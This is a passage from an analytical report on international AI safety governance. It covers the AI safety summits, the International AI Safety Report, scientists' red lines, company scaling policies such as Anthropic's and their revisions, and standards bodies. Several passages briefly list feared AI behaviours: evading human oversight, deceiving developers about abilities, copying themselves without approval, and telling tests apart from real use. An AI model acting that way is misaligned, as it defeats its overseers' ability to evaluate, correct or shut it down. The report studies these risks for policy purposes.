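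The Future of Life Institute has also made proposals for successive summits. Its *AI Safety Summits* lists recommendations for Bletchley, Paris and New Delhi, and a statement before Seoul that asked for a coordinator to manage cooperation between the national AI safety institutes. The organization had a staff member in charge of its summit work and held breakfast discussions in Paris in the months before the French summit. Such persistence means a proposal is ready if a sympathetic host comes along, but it does not seem to make hosts sympathetic.

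### The dispute over philanthropic money

In the autumn of 2023, the news organisation Politico published two investigations into the people advising governments on AI. In the first, published in September, Politico argued that researchers preoccupied with extreme risks, many of them linked to the effective altruism movement, were shaping Sunak's plans. Effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers, and some have concluded that preventing an AI catastrophe is among the best ways to do it.

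The second, in October, reported that Open Philanthropy, a funder backed mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, was paying for fellows who worked on AI policy in Congress and federal agencies. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which ran the fellowships. Critics said the fellows drew attention away from present harms, and that rules such as licences for powerful models would protect the largest companies from competition. They also pointed to links between the funder and some of those companies. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017.

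Horizon denied that its purpose was to promote one view of AI risk, and Open Philanthropy stressed that Horizon operated independently. Defenders pointed out that legislators' offices have small budgets and often rely on outside fellows for technical knowledge. Advice can be correct whatever the fellow's motives. People who had never received Open Philanthropy's money, including some of the field's most senior scientists, shared the concern about extreme risks.

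Critics also question who else could afford to take part. AlgorithmWatch's *AI Safety Summit* criticised Bletchley for concentrating on hypothetical futures. It cited Kenyan workers paid between $1.32 and $2 an hour to label disturbing material for ChatGPT, and residents of Quilicura in Chile, where a Google data centre could make drought worse. Neither group had a comparable network of funded specialists in government. This is close to what Gamson meant by stable unrepresentation, which can happen without anyone acting in bad faith.

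The later summits are evidence against the stronger charge that donors bought the agenda. Frontier safety lost its prominence in Paris even though GovAI, which Open Philanthropy had supported, was better connected in early 2025 than in mid-2023. Donors can pay for people to write proposals and be available when officials seek advice, as Sunak's government often did, but Macron's government had other priorities at the time.

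### A report that governments commission but do not approve

The Bletchley summit's most lasting benefit to researchers was the International AI Safety Report, which Britain commissioned from Bengio. A secretariat in Britain's AI Safety Institute supports the work, and the UK government (2025) committed to providing the secretariat until the participating countries agree on a long-term international home.

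The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out the rules for the first edition. The chair appoints the writers and makes the final decisions on scope, wording and membership of the writing group. Governments nominate an expert advisory panel, originally one person for each nation at Bletchley and one for the United Nations. The panel meets at least twice for each report and comments on drafts. If its members cannot agree on a point, the chair decides, and members who still object can have their views recorded in a footnote or an appendix. The report may not recommend policies.

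The British government said that the IPCC had inspired these principles. But governments approve the IPCC's summaries for policymakers line by line, by consensus. This is slow, and a single government can weaken a sentence, but afterwards no government can easily claim that it never accepted the findings. Bengio's panel has no such veto. In the earlier five-state example, the state that wants the loosest rules cannot weaken the text, but can ignore it.

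The United States supported the 2025 edition of the report. It commented on drafts of the 2026 edition but declined to back the final version, as Bengio confirmed, and didn't publicly explain why. The report still came out on schedule, with nominees from 29 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN. If publication had required American approval, the report might have been much weaker or might not have appeared at all. But it lost the backing of the country with most of the leading AI developers.

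Four sets of publications had appeared by early 2026:

- May 2024: an interim report, in time for the Seoul summit.
- January 2025: the first full report, shortly before Paris.
- October and November 2025: two short updates, because capabilities were changing too fast for a yearly report.
- February 2026: the second full report, shortly before New Delhi.

In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) group AI risks into malicious use, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons; malfunctions, such as loss of control; and wider effects on society, including on jobs and human autonomy. In assessing safeguards, they found that testing before release had become less reliable because models more often distinguish a test from real use. They also found that 12 companies had published or updated safety frameworks during 2025. They describe an "evidence dilemma"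 for policymakers, in which acting early may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for proof may leave society exposed.

The 2026 edition concentrates on what it calls emerging risks, those at the frontier of AI capabilities, and leaves out bias, environmental damage, privacy and copyright, which the 2025 edition covered. Bengio and colleagues say they narrowed the scope because rigorous analysis is most useful where uncertainty is greatest and because the UN's new scientific panel would look at broader effects. Both reasons are sensible, but the decision is still a form of agenda-setting, because ministers who read only this report will find less about discrimination than they would have a year earlier.

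The chair is independent, but others still influence the report. The secretariat helps to recruit writers and advises on making the text suitable for policymakers. Industry reviewers of the 2026 edition included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The many civil society reviewers included Carnegie, GovAI and CLTR, which had all made proposals before Bletchley. GovAI and CLTR also each had a staff member in the writing group. Reviewers can only comment, and it would be odd to assess the leading models without consulting the companies that build them, but some of the people who contributed to the report were already involved in the debate.

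#### Do the findings reach the declarations?

There is little evidence that the report influenced summit texts. Ministers in Seoul welcomed the interim version, and their statement described severe risks in some detail, including models that evade human oversight, deceive people or copy themselves without permission, and models that help someone make chemical or biological weapons. The interim report discussed similar risks, but ministers could have written the same passage without Bengio's report. Britain, which co-organised the Seoul summit, had discussed similar risks in a paper it published seven months earlier.

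The Paris summit is a better test, because the host was less interested in the subject and the first full report had just appeared. The summit's statement does not mention biological weapons or loss of control. The report was nearly 300 pages long and came out less than two weeks before the meeting, so it was unlikely to change a text that diplomats had been negotiating for months.

As host of the New Delhi summit, India adapted the report to its own agenda. India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, wrote in a foreword that safety was closely tied to inclusion, and called for fair access to computing power and data. The British minister wrote in another foreword that a shared understanding would build trust and enable adoption. Both governments could endorse the same evidence and draw different conclusions from it, because the rules prevent the report from drawing any. In an interview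 Transformer published on launch day, the report's chair, Yoshua Bengio, said he did not expect treaties in New Delhi but thought that summits helped countries coordinate informally.

The *International AI Safety Report* may have more influence through its panel members than through declarations. According to the UK government's notice on the panel, members are expected to share and promote the findings in their own countries. Canada nominated its chief science adviser, who can take the findings directly to ministers, while Brazil nominated a university professor, who may have less direct access.

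Its ideas have also appeared in another forum. In July 2026 the UN's scientific panel on AI, which Bengio co-chairs, raised the evidence dilemma in its preliminary findings, warning that by the time evidence is clear it may be too late to act on it, as Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) reported. This resembles the process Haas describes, in which an expert carries an interpretation from one institution into the next.

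### Talks between Chinese and Western scientists

Scientists can also meet when their governments find it awkward to do so, in unofficial meetings that diplomats call track two. Bengio and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, convened the International Dialogues on AI Safety with two Chinese computer scientists, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang. The dialogues began in October 2023 at Ditchley Park in England and continued in Beijing and Venice in 2024 and in Shanghai in 2025.

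The Ditchley participants agreed on much more than governments did at Bletchley. They called for compulsory registration of models above a certain capability, independent audits, and red lines that would trigger the immediate shutdown of a system and all its copies. They also wanted developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budget on safety. In Beijing the following March, participants specified the red lines, saying that no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, take steps to increase its power unduly, help to design weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks, or deceive its developers about its abilities.

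The first statement became public on 31 October 2023, the day before Bletchley opened, which left hardly any time to change the declaration. The Beijing list was better timed, coming two months before ministers in Seoul described several of the same behaviours as severe risks. But the ministers did not adopt the limits the scientists had proposed. China did not sign the Seoul statement, so if the dialogues were meant to win Chinese officials' support, they had not done so by then.

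One of the scientists' requests at Ditchley was that governments preserve the capacity to shut systems down safely. Three years later, the ability to shut models down became one of the subjects of the Paris Declaration of November 2026. There was a summer of serious incidents in between, and those incidents are a more obvious cause than the scientists' request.

The dialogues have probably done more to build relationships and a common vocabulary than to advance the scientists' joint demands. Yao, Zhang and Russell later became senior advisers to Bengio's report, so Chinese and Western scientists had a route into a government-commissioned document even when those demands went unanswered.

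The Singapore Consensus of May 2025 lists research priorities in three areas: assessing risks, building systems that are trustworthy from the start, and keeping control of systems after deployment through monitoring and intervention. It came out of a conference that the Singaporean government supported, held while many AI researchers were in the city for a major machine-learning conference. More than 100 people from 11 countries took part, including researchers from leading American companies and Chinese institutions.

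The Singapore Consensus argues that rivals can share some safety research without giving up a competitive advantage, much as competing airlines gain from sharing information about accidents. It proposes no government restrictions. Singapore also had its own reasons to sponsor it, as a small country on good terms with both the US and China that already had an AI safety institute. However, the Consensus lists priorities without providing money for them. A funder can cite it to justify a grant it would have made anyway, so the proof of its influence would be increased funding for a neglected topic on the list.

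### Red lines and superintelligence

Two later appeals asked governments for prohibitions. One was the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which the journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate Maria Ressa announced on 22 September 2025, during the UN General Assembly's high-level week. Ressa now co-chairs the UN panel with Bengio. More than 200 prominent people and over 70 organisations asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on uses and behaviours of AI that should never be allowed, with effective enforcement. The suggested prohibitions included giving AI control of nuclear weapons, using it for mass surveillance, and letting systems copy themselves without human approval.

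A month later the Future of Life Institute published its Statement on Superintelligence, meaning AI that would outperform humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. The signatories called for a ban on developing it until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that this could be done safely and controllably. Hinton and Bengio signed again, this time with Steve Bannon, Prince Harry and a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff. More than 100,000 people eventually added their names.

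States have not adopted either demand so far. The number and variety of signatories do not explain why the earlier efforts succeeded and these have not, since the Singapore Consensus had only around a hundred participants, none of them royalty.

| Request | Cost to states | Precision | Government sponsor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise extinction risk, May 2023 | None | One general priority | Sunak and von der Leyen quoted it |
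| International AI Safety Report | Small | Named chair, fixed rules | Britain |
| Singapore Consensus | Very small | List of research topics | Singapore |
| Six-month pause, March 2023 | High for countries with leading developers | Fixed period, with GPT-4 as the reference point | None |
| Red lines | Varies; high if enforced | Examples and a deadline, with the final list left to states | None |
| Superintelligence prohibition | Very high for countries with leading developers | General aim, with conditions that are hard to measure | None |

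A statement's precision is a poor predictor of whether leaders will take it up. The pause letter was fairly exact and failed, while leaders quoted the vaguer extinction statement. Vagueness helps when a statement only asks people to acknowledge a problem, but it seriously weakens a call for a prohibition, because somebody has to decide whether a particular company has broken the rule. A developer can train a more capable model without knowing in advance whether it will count as superintelligent, and the superintelligence statement does not specify who would judge whether a scientific consensus exists. Its supporters can reply that definitions don't belong in a short public statement and that treaty negotiators would supply them, as they have for weapons and substances.

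How much states would have to give up fits the pattern better. None of the successes required a state to give up a product, a weapon or a lead over its rivals. The red-lines call is partly an exception, because most governments would give up little by accepting some of its suggestions. The EU has already prohibited certain uses, such as social scoring, under its AI Act, but a worldwide red line would need the consent of the governments it restricts.

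Every success also had a government sponsor, and none of the failures did. But governments prefer to sponsor cheap proposals that suit them, so sponsorship and cost are not separate explanations. The pattern therefore doesn't show that campaigners should look for a sponsor first. The six cases are also not a fair sample, because they are well known and nobody has counted the inexpensive proposals that officials received and forgot.

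Unmet demands can still change what counts as moderate. One suggestion from Garfinkel and Heim's workshop was that companies might promise to pause if a safety test gave certain results. In Seoul, sixteen companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below limits they had set themselves. This conditional pause was probably easier to accept after a year of argument about an unconditional one. Similarly, the Finnish and Norwegian call for control of frontier models, which did not specify its capability thresholds, came almost exactly a year after the red-lines appeal.

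More than 20 researchers tried the older method in September 2026, with a paper on an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI systems speed up the development of their successors. The Brazilian magazine Exame reported that some of the paper's tentative extrapolations had AI automating months-long research projects by mid-2028. It is hard to tell whether any official response was to the paper rather than to the hacking incidents and executives' appeals of the same period. A response specific to the paper would address AI research done by AI, for instance by making companies report how much of their research they have automated. The Paris Declaration's main safeguards would be useful against an intelligence explosion, but researchers had asked for them years before the paper.

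## How do companies shape the commitments they are asked to make?

Only companies can make the commitments that researchers ask of them. A government that wants developers to test their models needs them to sign, and often needs their help deciding what the tests should measure. Companies can therefore influence commitments in four ways. They can publish a policy that officials use as a template for the whole industry, supply expertise that governments lack, or attend meetings and lobby the people who draft the text. They can also refuse to sign, or sign and then fail to cooperate.

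In 2023 governments badly needed AI companies' expertise. The UK Government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), a paper on company practices published five days before the Bletchley summit, acknowledged "a large information asymmetry" between developers and those who oversee them. It recommended letting outside testers train a model further and examine versions without safety features. Only the developer can allow either, so governments needed a company's permission to check its claims in these ways.

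Companies also had early access to the organisers. Clifford and Black began discussions with leading AI developers in early September, at the same time as their formal talks with other governments, according to the UK Government's *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023).

Lobbying is harder to trace because it usually happens in private. In June 2023, TIME published documents showing that OpenAI had urged EU officials in 2022 not to treat general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 as high-risk in themselves. The European Parliament's text did not treat them that way. Google and Microsoft had made similar arguments, so the documents don't show how much difference OpenAI's lobbying made. They became public only because TIME obtained them through a freedom of information request.

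A company can also agree to a commitment and then delay carrying it out. Politico reported in late April 2024 that three of the four major developers that had agreed to the Bletchley testing plan had not yet given Britain's AI Safety Institute pre-release access to their models, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

### How one template reached Seoul

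The promise that sixteen companies made in Seoul, not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not control, began as a proposal from a non-profit. ARC Evals, a group that tests models for dangerous capabilities and is now called METR, was developing the idea of a responsible scaling policy in 2023. Under such a policy, a developer specifies which capabilities it can handle safely with its current protections, and when it would stop until the protections improve. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) lists five components:

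- limits, the dangerous capabilities that would make it unsafe to continue
- protections, the measures needed to contain the risks
- evaluation, the procedures for noticing early that a model is approaching a limit
- response, including readiness to pause
- accountability, so that outsiders can tell whether the company is keeping its word

Anthropic published the first such policy by a major developer on 19 September 2023, crediting ARC Evals (now METR) and emerging government proposals in Britain, the EU and the United States (Anthropic, 2023). In *Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the AI Safety Summit* (2023), Anthropic's chief executive said he had spent 10 to 20 per cent of his time on the policy for three months, written several drafts from scratch and devised its system of AI safety levels. METR has the best claim to having originated the general idea, while Anthropic has the best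 claim to having produced the first working version.

Each safety level in Anthropic's policy paired dangerous capabilities with the safeguards they required. Anthropic put Claude 2, its model at the time, at level 2. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with existing tools such as search engines, or if it succeeded half the time on a set of tasks related to copying itself and surviving without human help.

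Anthropic would test a model every three months and each time its "effective compute" grew fourfold. Effective compute measures the computation used in training and also counts improvements in method. The tests were meant to give a warning while a model would still need about six times as much effective compute to become dangerous. If a model fell just short of triggering the warning in one test, the next test should trigger it after at most a fourfold increase, before the model became dangerous. If a warning came before the safeguards for the next level were ready, Anthropic would pause training.

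In the same month, Britain's technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, asked leading companies to publish their safety policies. The request covered nine areas, and the first was "responsible capability scaling", a practice Anthropic had just published. When the answers appeared on 27 October, the UK Government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies* described capability scaling as something several companies were already doing. Anthropic's reply, *Responsible Capability Scaling*, called Britain's support for the approach heartening and expressed hope that all frontier developers would adopt it.

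It is unclear whether Donelan or Anthropic first spoke publicly about responsible scaling. METR's post cites both, along with a California state senator, as having discussed it, and mentions consultations with several parties. The idea was probably circulating among officials, companies and researchers before any of them published it.

Amodei openly wanted governments to use his company's work. He told the Bletchley summit that scaling policies were a "prototype" for regulation, and that governments could turn their best elements into rules for testing and auditing. The Seoul commitments followed six months later. AGORA, an archive of AI governance documents, has a copy, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), which can be compared with the two earlier texts.

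| | Anthropic's policy, September 2023 | British paper, October 2023 | Seoul commitments, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | Dangerous capabilities defined by the company, one with a numerical test | "Specific, testable observations", set in consultation with governments and others | The point at which severe risks "would be deemed intolerable", with input from home governments "as appropriate" |
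| Testing | At every fourfold increase in effective compute and every three months | Before, during and after training, and after release; outside testers, especially before release | Before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training |
| Stopping | Pause training or delay release if safeguards are not ready | Prepare to pause training or reduce access | In the extreme, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" |
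| Informing governments | Consult them before loosening the policy in an extreme emergency | Tell them when a model reaches a threshold, and again before release | Share details unsuitable for publication with trusted actors, including home governments, "as appropriate" |

The Seoul text includes all five components of METR's list, though in a different order. It asks companies to assess risks, set thresholds, explain their safeguards, decide in advance how to respond if a model crosses a threshold, and account for what they have done. By the test of wording, this is one of the clearest cases of influence in the summit series.

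Governments added requirements that thresholds align with international agreements a company's home government had joined, and that companies explain how they chose the thresholds and give examples of intolerable risk. They also set the Paris summit as the deadline. Most importantly, Britain and South Korea extended the promise to companies that had no such policy, including Samsung, the French company Mistral AI and the Chinese company Zhipu.

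The text became less exact as it developed. The final version leaves out Anthropic's testing intervals and the British suggestion that a company tell the authorities whenever a model reaches a threshold. It uses the phrase "as appropriate" four times in eight paragraphs. The companies may have objected to stronger wording, or officials may have guessed that they would. Officials may also have wanted one text to suit sixteen companies with very different products. We would need to see the drafts to know which explanation is right.

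The promise to stop required little new from some signatories. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published policies by the time of the summit, Google DeepMind only four days earlier. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that all three policies already included conditions for halting development and deployment. The rule of anticipated reactions applies here, because the hosts asked the leading developers for something they had already agreed to do.

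### The list that began at the White House

The other template was the set of voluntary commitments by Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI that the Biden administration announced on 21 July 2023. The companies promised to have people test their models by trying to make them misbehave, share information about risks, protect unreleased models from theft, and make it easy for outsiders to report flaws. They also promised to help users recognise AI-generated material, publish their models' abilities and limits, prioritise research on risks to society, and develop AI to address major social problems.

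The administration had discussed the commitments with 20 other governments, and said they were meant to complement the British summit and Japan's leadership of the G7's Hiroshima Process. In an October paper, Britain traced six of its nine recommended processes to the July commitments. It also asked the same seven companies for their policies.

The G7's code of conduct has eleven actions. Most cover the same topics as the July list, including testing, security, public reporting, labels for AI-generated material and research on risks. The G7 governments added work on international technical standards and protection for personal data and intellectual property. They also asked organisations to disclose their policies for governing and managing risk. The companies' promises were available when officials needed to fill in the details. But the G7 leaders had agreed to start the process in May,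 two months before the White House announcement, so the overlap does not mean that the companies put AI on the G7's agenda.

The most direct borrowing was in Seoul, where the opening paragraphs of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments repeated all eight of the July promises in nearly the same words and called them "current best practices". Companies in South Korea, France, the United Arab Emirates and China signed up to a list that seven American companies had agreed with the US government ten months earlier.

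It is harder to tell who wrote the list, because the administration negotiated with the companies in private and the published text does not show which side suggested what. Several items were things the companies already did or had good reason to do, such as protecting their models from theft. The list contained no capability thresholds and no promise to stop development, which is why the scaling policies made such a difference at Seoul.

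### What the companies published

In the civil society count mentioned earlier, only six of the sixteen original signatories had fully complied after the Paris deadline. More organisations had joined the commitments by then, according to the UK Government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The number of published frameworks has since grown, but a good framework is harder to produce than a weak one.

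*Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025) scored the frameworks of twelve developers. The median score was about 18 per cent, while a company that copied the best practices found among the twelve would score 54 per cent. These percentages depend on the assessors' criteria, and a low score does not prove that a company is careless in practice. But the comparison with the best existing practices is harder to dismiss, because at least one competitor had already adopted each of them.

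The assessment also found many commitments too vague for an outsider to predict what a company would do or tell whether it had kept its promise. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) found no public framework for at least three of the developers it compared. Its companion comparison, *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), found that OpenAI had not explained how it defined its thresholds. Google DeepMind's framework attributed its thresholds to "ongoing analysis" without giving details. Both companies had promised in Seoul to explain how they chose their thresholds.

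A government that wanted to enforce the commitments would first have to deal with these gaps. It could easily show that a company had no framework, but it would struggle to show that a company had broken its framework if outsiders couldn't measure the thresholds. In 2023, the British paper had recommended thresholds specific enough that observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had reached them. The Seoul text kept a weaker version of this recommendation, saying that it "should be possible" to assess whether a model had breached a threshold.

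### How Anthropic changed its promise

A company can revise a policy it wrote itself. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that would keep the risks acceptable. Anthropic replaced the policy with a third version on 24 February 2026, four days after the New Delhi summit, where companies had announced further voluntary commitments.

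Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company's main justification was a collective action problem: catastrophic risk depends on every leading developer, so one that stops alone may fall behind without making the world safer. Anthropic argues in the new policy, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, that in such a race "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments did not make sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

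Anthropic (2026) presented the change as a way to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes a safety roadmap, regular risk reports and a procedure for external review. According to its log of changes, the company also expanded the ways employees can report possible violations. The policy opens with recommendations for the whole industry, so part of Anthropic's own promise became a proposal for others to adopt.

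Holden Karnofsky, who had helped METR present the original idea in 2023 and later joined Anthropic, argued for the revision. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, he recalled hoping that company policies would become a floor for regulation if governments were willing to act, and the best available substitute if they were not. He denied that a substantial voluntary pause had been a main goal. The first hope has partly come true, since the EU's code of practice asks for similar frameworks and a California law of September 2025 requires large developers to publish one and follow it.

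The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objected that the company had abandoned many earlier commitments, including one not to go ahead when doing so would be dangerous. The objection has force because the problem of competition was already known. METR had discussed it in 2023, and suggested that a policy could allow a company to continue if its rivals' work was creating unacceptable risks. The company would first have to exhaust the alternatives, including pressing hard for regulation, and then tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its own work was no longer safe. Anthropic's first policy also had an exception, but only for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state heading recklessly towards global catastrophe, which is much less common than ordinary commercial rivalry.

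Anthropic did not need anyone else's permission to make the change. Its 2023 policy required the board to approve any change after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a panel with no financial stake in the company, and required the change to be published before it took effect. The Seoul commitments also allow companies' approaches, including the promise not to develop or deploy, to "evolve" if companies publish their reasons. A critic could argue that this clause lets a company change its methods but not give up on managing the risk effectively. The commitments do not name anyone to settle that disagreement.

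Anthropic issued four versions of its policy between September 2023 and May 2025. The changelog in a later edition of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four more revisions between the February rewrite and 8 July 2026. Some of these may have been minor, and frequent changes are reasonable when the technology is moving so fast. But they make it hard for a government to treat a company's policy as a stable international commitment.

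### Asking everyone to slow down

A company that will not slow down alone can still call for the whole industry to slow down together. Amodei did so on 12 September 2026 in "We Must Pace the Frontier". The essay proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of development across the industry, and seeking cooperation between governments. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for others. AI company employees supported a similar idea in a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier".

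OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace development and promised to match the commitment on evaluators, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). Elon Musk posted that "Dario is right". Mark Zuckerberg instead pointed to Meta's own delay of a model and implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). A common slowdown would probably hurt the leading companies less than those trying to catch up, but this does not prove that either side had commercial motives.

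Governments were more willing to discuss evaluating AI than the pace of its development. On 29 September, Donald Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, external auditors and board oversight, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). The Paris Declaration also covered independent evaluation but did not set a slower pace of development.

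Amodei's essay may have helped make independent evaluation more acceptable, since two leading companies had then offered it. But the idea was not new, and the summer's hacking incidents had already given officials a reason to act. A better sign of his influence would be the adoption of a proposal more specific to his essay, such as evaluators working inside companies or a common limit on the speed of development. Through November, governments had not adopted a common limit, even though the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI had accepted the principle and briefed the UN Security Council.

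### Capture or necessary knowledge

Critics describe companies' influence over AI policy as regulatory capture, meaning that rules come to serve an industry at the public's expense. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about how this could happen in the United States. The experts most often named agenda-setting as a channel of influence (15 experts), followed by advocacy, which includes lobbying (13), influence over academic research (10) and control of information (9). They mainly worried that capture would prevent regulation, weaken it, or make it overemphasise some goals at the expense of others.

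The interviews are useful evidence of which channels informed people consider important, but the number of experts who mention a channel does not measure how much it changes policy. Seventeen people are too few to represent everyone working on AI policy, and some may have been repeating the same well-known stories. They were also discussing American policy, where companies face one government that can legislate, rather than summits, where that government is one of many participants. Showing that a company changed a particular commitment requires evidence from texts and dates, like that available for the scaling policies.

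Some of that evidence supports the charge of capture. Companies supplied much of the language for commitments about their own conduct, and the finished texts let them choose the thresholds and judge whether they had crossed them. The Seoul commitments include no licences, compulsory audits or legal liability. The template also fits the complaint of Bletchley's critics about the summit's topics. Anthropic's first policy explicitly covered only disasters on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and left bias and misinformation to the company's other work.

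The opposite reading is that governments needed the companies' knowledge, and that some companies were unusually frank about the dangers of their products. An industry trying to avoid scrutiny would not normally tell ministers that its next product might help someone build a biological weapon. METR and Amodei both insisted that voluntary policies were no substitute for regulation. The summits may also have changed the companies. Velasco and colleagues, some of whom had a stake in the conclusion, credited the summits with strengthening the companies' safety teams.

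The comparison of texts does not completely fit either reading. If Anthropic had written its template to keep the rules weak, the governments' work on it should have made the Seoul version stricter, but that version was looser on testing. Sixteen companies had to accept the same words, so the least willing important signatory could set the limit, much as the state at 1 does in the five-state example. That would have diluted the text even without lobbying. A company can therefore weaken a commitment just by being hard to persuade, a form of power that would not appear in a register of lobbyists.

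Most valuably, the companies gained the right to judge their own compliance. Governments had reasonable grounds for borrowing the companies' technical language in 2023, when hardly anyone outside the industry could have written it. They had less reason to let the companies assess themselves, and the British paper had already suggested external verification and thresholds that outsiders could check. Officials could use that approach only if they had their own testers and the companies gave them access.

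## Who decides what standards bodies and testing institutes work on?

Outsiders can check whether a model has crossed a company's safety threshold only if they agree on how to measure this. Standards bodies work on this problem by publishing documents that specify how to do or measure something, and AI safety institutes work on it by running their own tests. Neither can order a company to change a model, but regulators and buyers often rely on their work.

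### Why a voluntary standard can matter more than a declaration

A hospital buying AI software can make it a condition of the contract that the supplier is certified under ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI systems. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published the standard in December 2023, and auditors can certify that a company meets it. The Bletchley Declaration is less useful to the hospital because it does not specify what a supplier has to do.

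Trade law gives international standards extra weight. Under a World Trade Organization agreement, governments should base their technical regulations on relevant international standards unless those standards would be ineffective or inappropriate. The joint ISO/IEC rules of procedure (2026) refer to this special status. A government whose AI rules differ from an ISO standard may have to justify the difference to its trading partners, even if its own experts opposed the standard.

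Regulators can also reward companies for following a standard. In the EU, a company that follows certain standards is legally presumed to comply with the law. The University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn* describes this incentive as impractical for most firms to ignore.

### How a subject becomes an ISO/IEC project

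SC 42, the ISO/IEC committee on AI, is part of JTC 1, a larger committee on information technology. JTC 1 involves 47 national standards bodies and more than 4,500 experts, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1's *JTC 1 Business Plan 2025* (2026). By July 2026, SC 42 had published 44 standards and was developing 48 more, according to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg. Each country has one national body, such as BSI in Britain or DIN in Germany. The bodies that participate fully in a committee, called P-members, decide by vote whether it takes on new work.

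A national body can propose a new standard. So can the committee's secretariat, another committee, the management of ISO or IEC, and an international membership organisation with the highest grade of liaison status. Companies and governments have to go through one of these bodies. A research group such as METR would too, because it is not a membership organisation.

The proposer must justify the project, supply a first draft or at least an outline, and nominate a project leader. Supplying the draft gives the proposer a modest form of proposal power, because others can amend it at several later stages.

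| Stage | What happens | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | P-members vote, normally over 12 weeks | Two-thirds of those voting approve, and enough of them nominate experts |
| Preparatory | Experts write a working draft | Consensus among the experts |
| Committee | National bodies comment on one or more drafts, normally for eight weeks each | Consensus among P-members, as judged by the chair |
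| Enquiry | National bodies vote over 12 weeks | Two-thirds of P-members' votes in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes against |
| Approval | National bodies vote on the final text over six weeks | The same as at the enquiry stage |
| Publication | ISO and IEC publish the standard within six weeks | |

Consensus here does not require unanimity. The chair has to hear sustained objections and try to resolve them, but may go ahead if that fails. In a summit negotiation, by contrast, a government that objects can usually keep a phrase out or refuse to sign.

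To see how the first ballot works, suppose a committee has 30 P-members and one of them proposes a standard for testing AI agents. Fifteen vote in favour, eight vote against and seven abstain. Abstentions do not count, so the proposal has 15 of 23 votes, or 65 per cent, and fails. But a vote against counts only if the national body gives its reasons. If one of the eight gave none, the proposal has 15 of 22 votes, or 68 per cent, and passes this part of the test.

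The proposal also needs people to work on it. At least five of the members voting in favour must nominate experts, or four if the committee has fewer than 17 P-members. If only four of the fifteen supporters in the example nominate experts, the proposer has two weeks to ask for another ballot, lasting four weeks, to find a fifth.

Half the committee can therefore commit all of it to a subject, and fewer can if many members abstain. If 23 members abstained, a vote of five to two would start the project, provided all five supporters nominated experts. A determined minority has a much better chance here than at a summit, but it needs specialists as well as votes, and poorer countries may have few specialists to spare.

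A standard typically takes about three years to develop. ISO and IEC automatically cancel a project that does not reach the approval stage within 36 months, unless the committee obtains an extension, which it can do once, for up to a year. A project that began in March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, could have run until March 2026 without an extension. Committees can publish a less formal technical specification in the meantime, which helps when a subject is changing quickly.

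### How the European Commission orders standards

The European Commission proposes EU laws and can request the standards that support them. For the AI Act, it sent a request in May 2023, and an amended one in 2025, to CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations made up of national standards bodies. The subjects come from the Act's requirements for high-risk systems and include risk management, data, human oversight, cybersecurity and quality management. Their joint committee, JTC 21, writes the standards.

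A standard written in response to such a request is a harmonised standard. It takes legal effect once the Commission has assessed it and published a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. For example, a company that sells software for ranking job applicants, which the Act treats as high-risk, must have a quality management system. If the company follows the harmonised standard, the authorities presume that its quality management system meets the requirements the standard covers. The company may use another method, but it must then show that the method satisfies the law.

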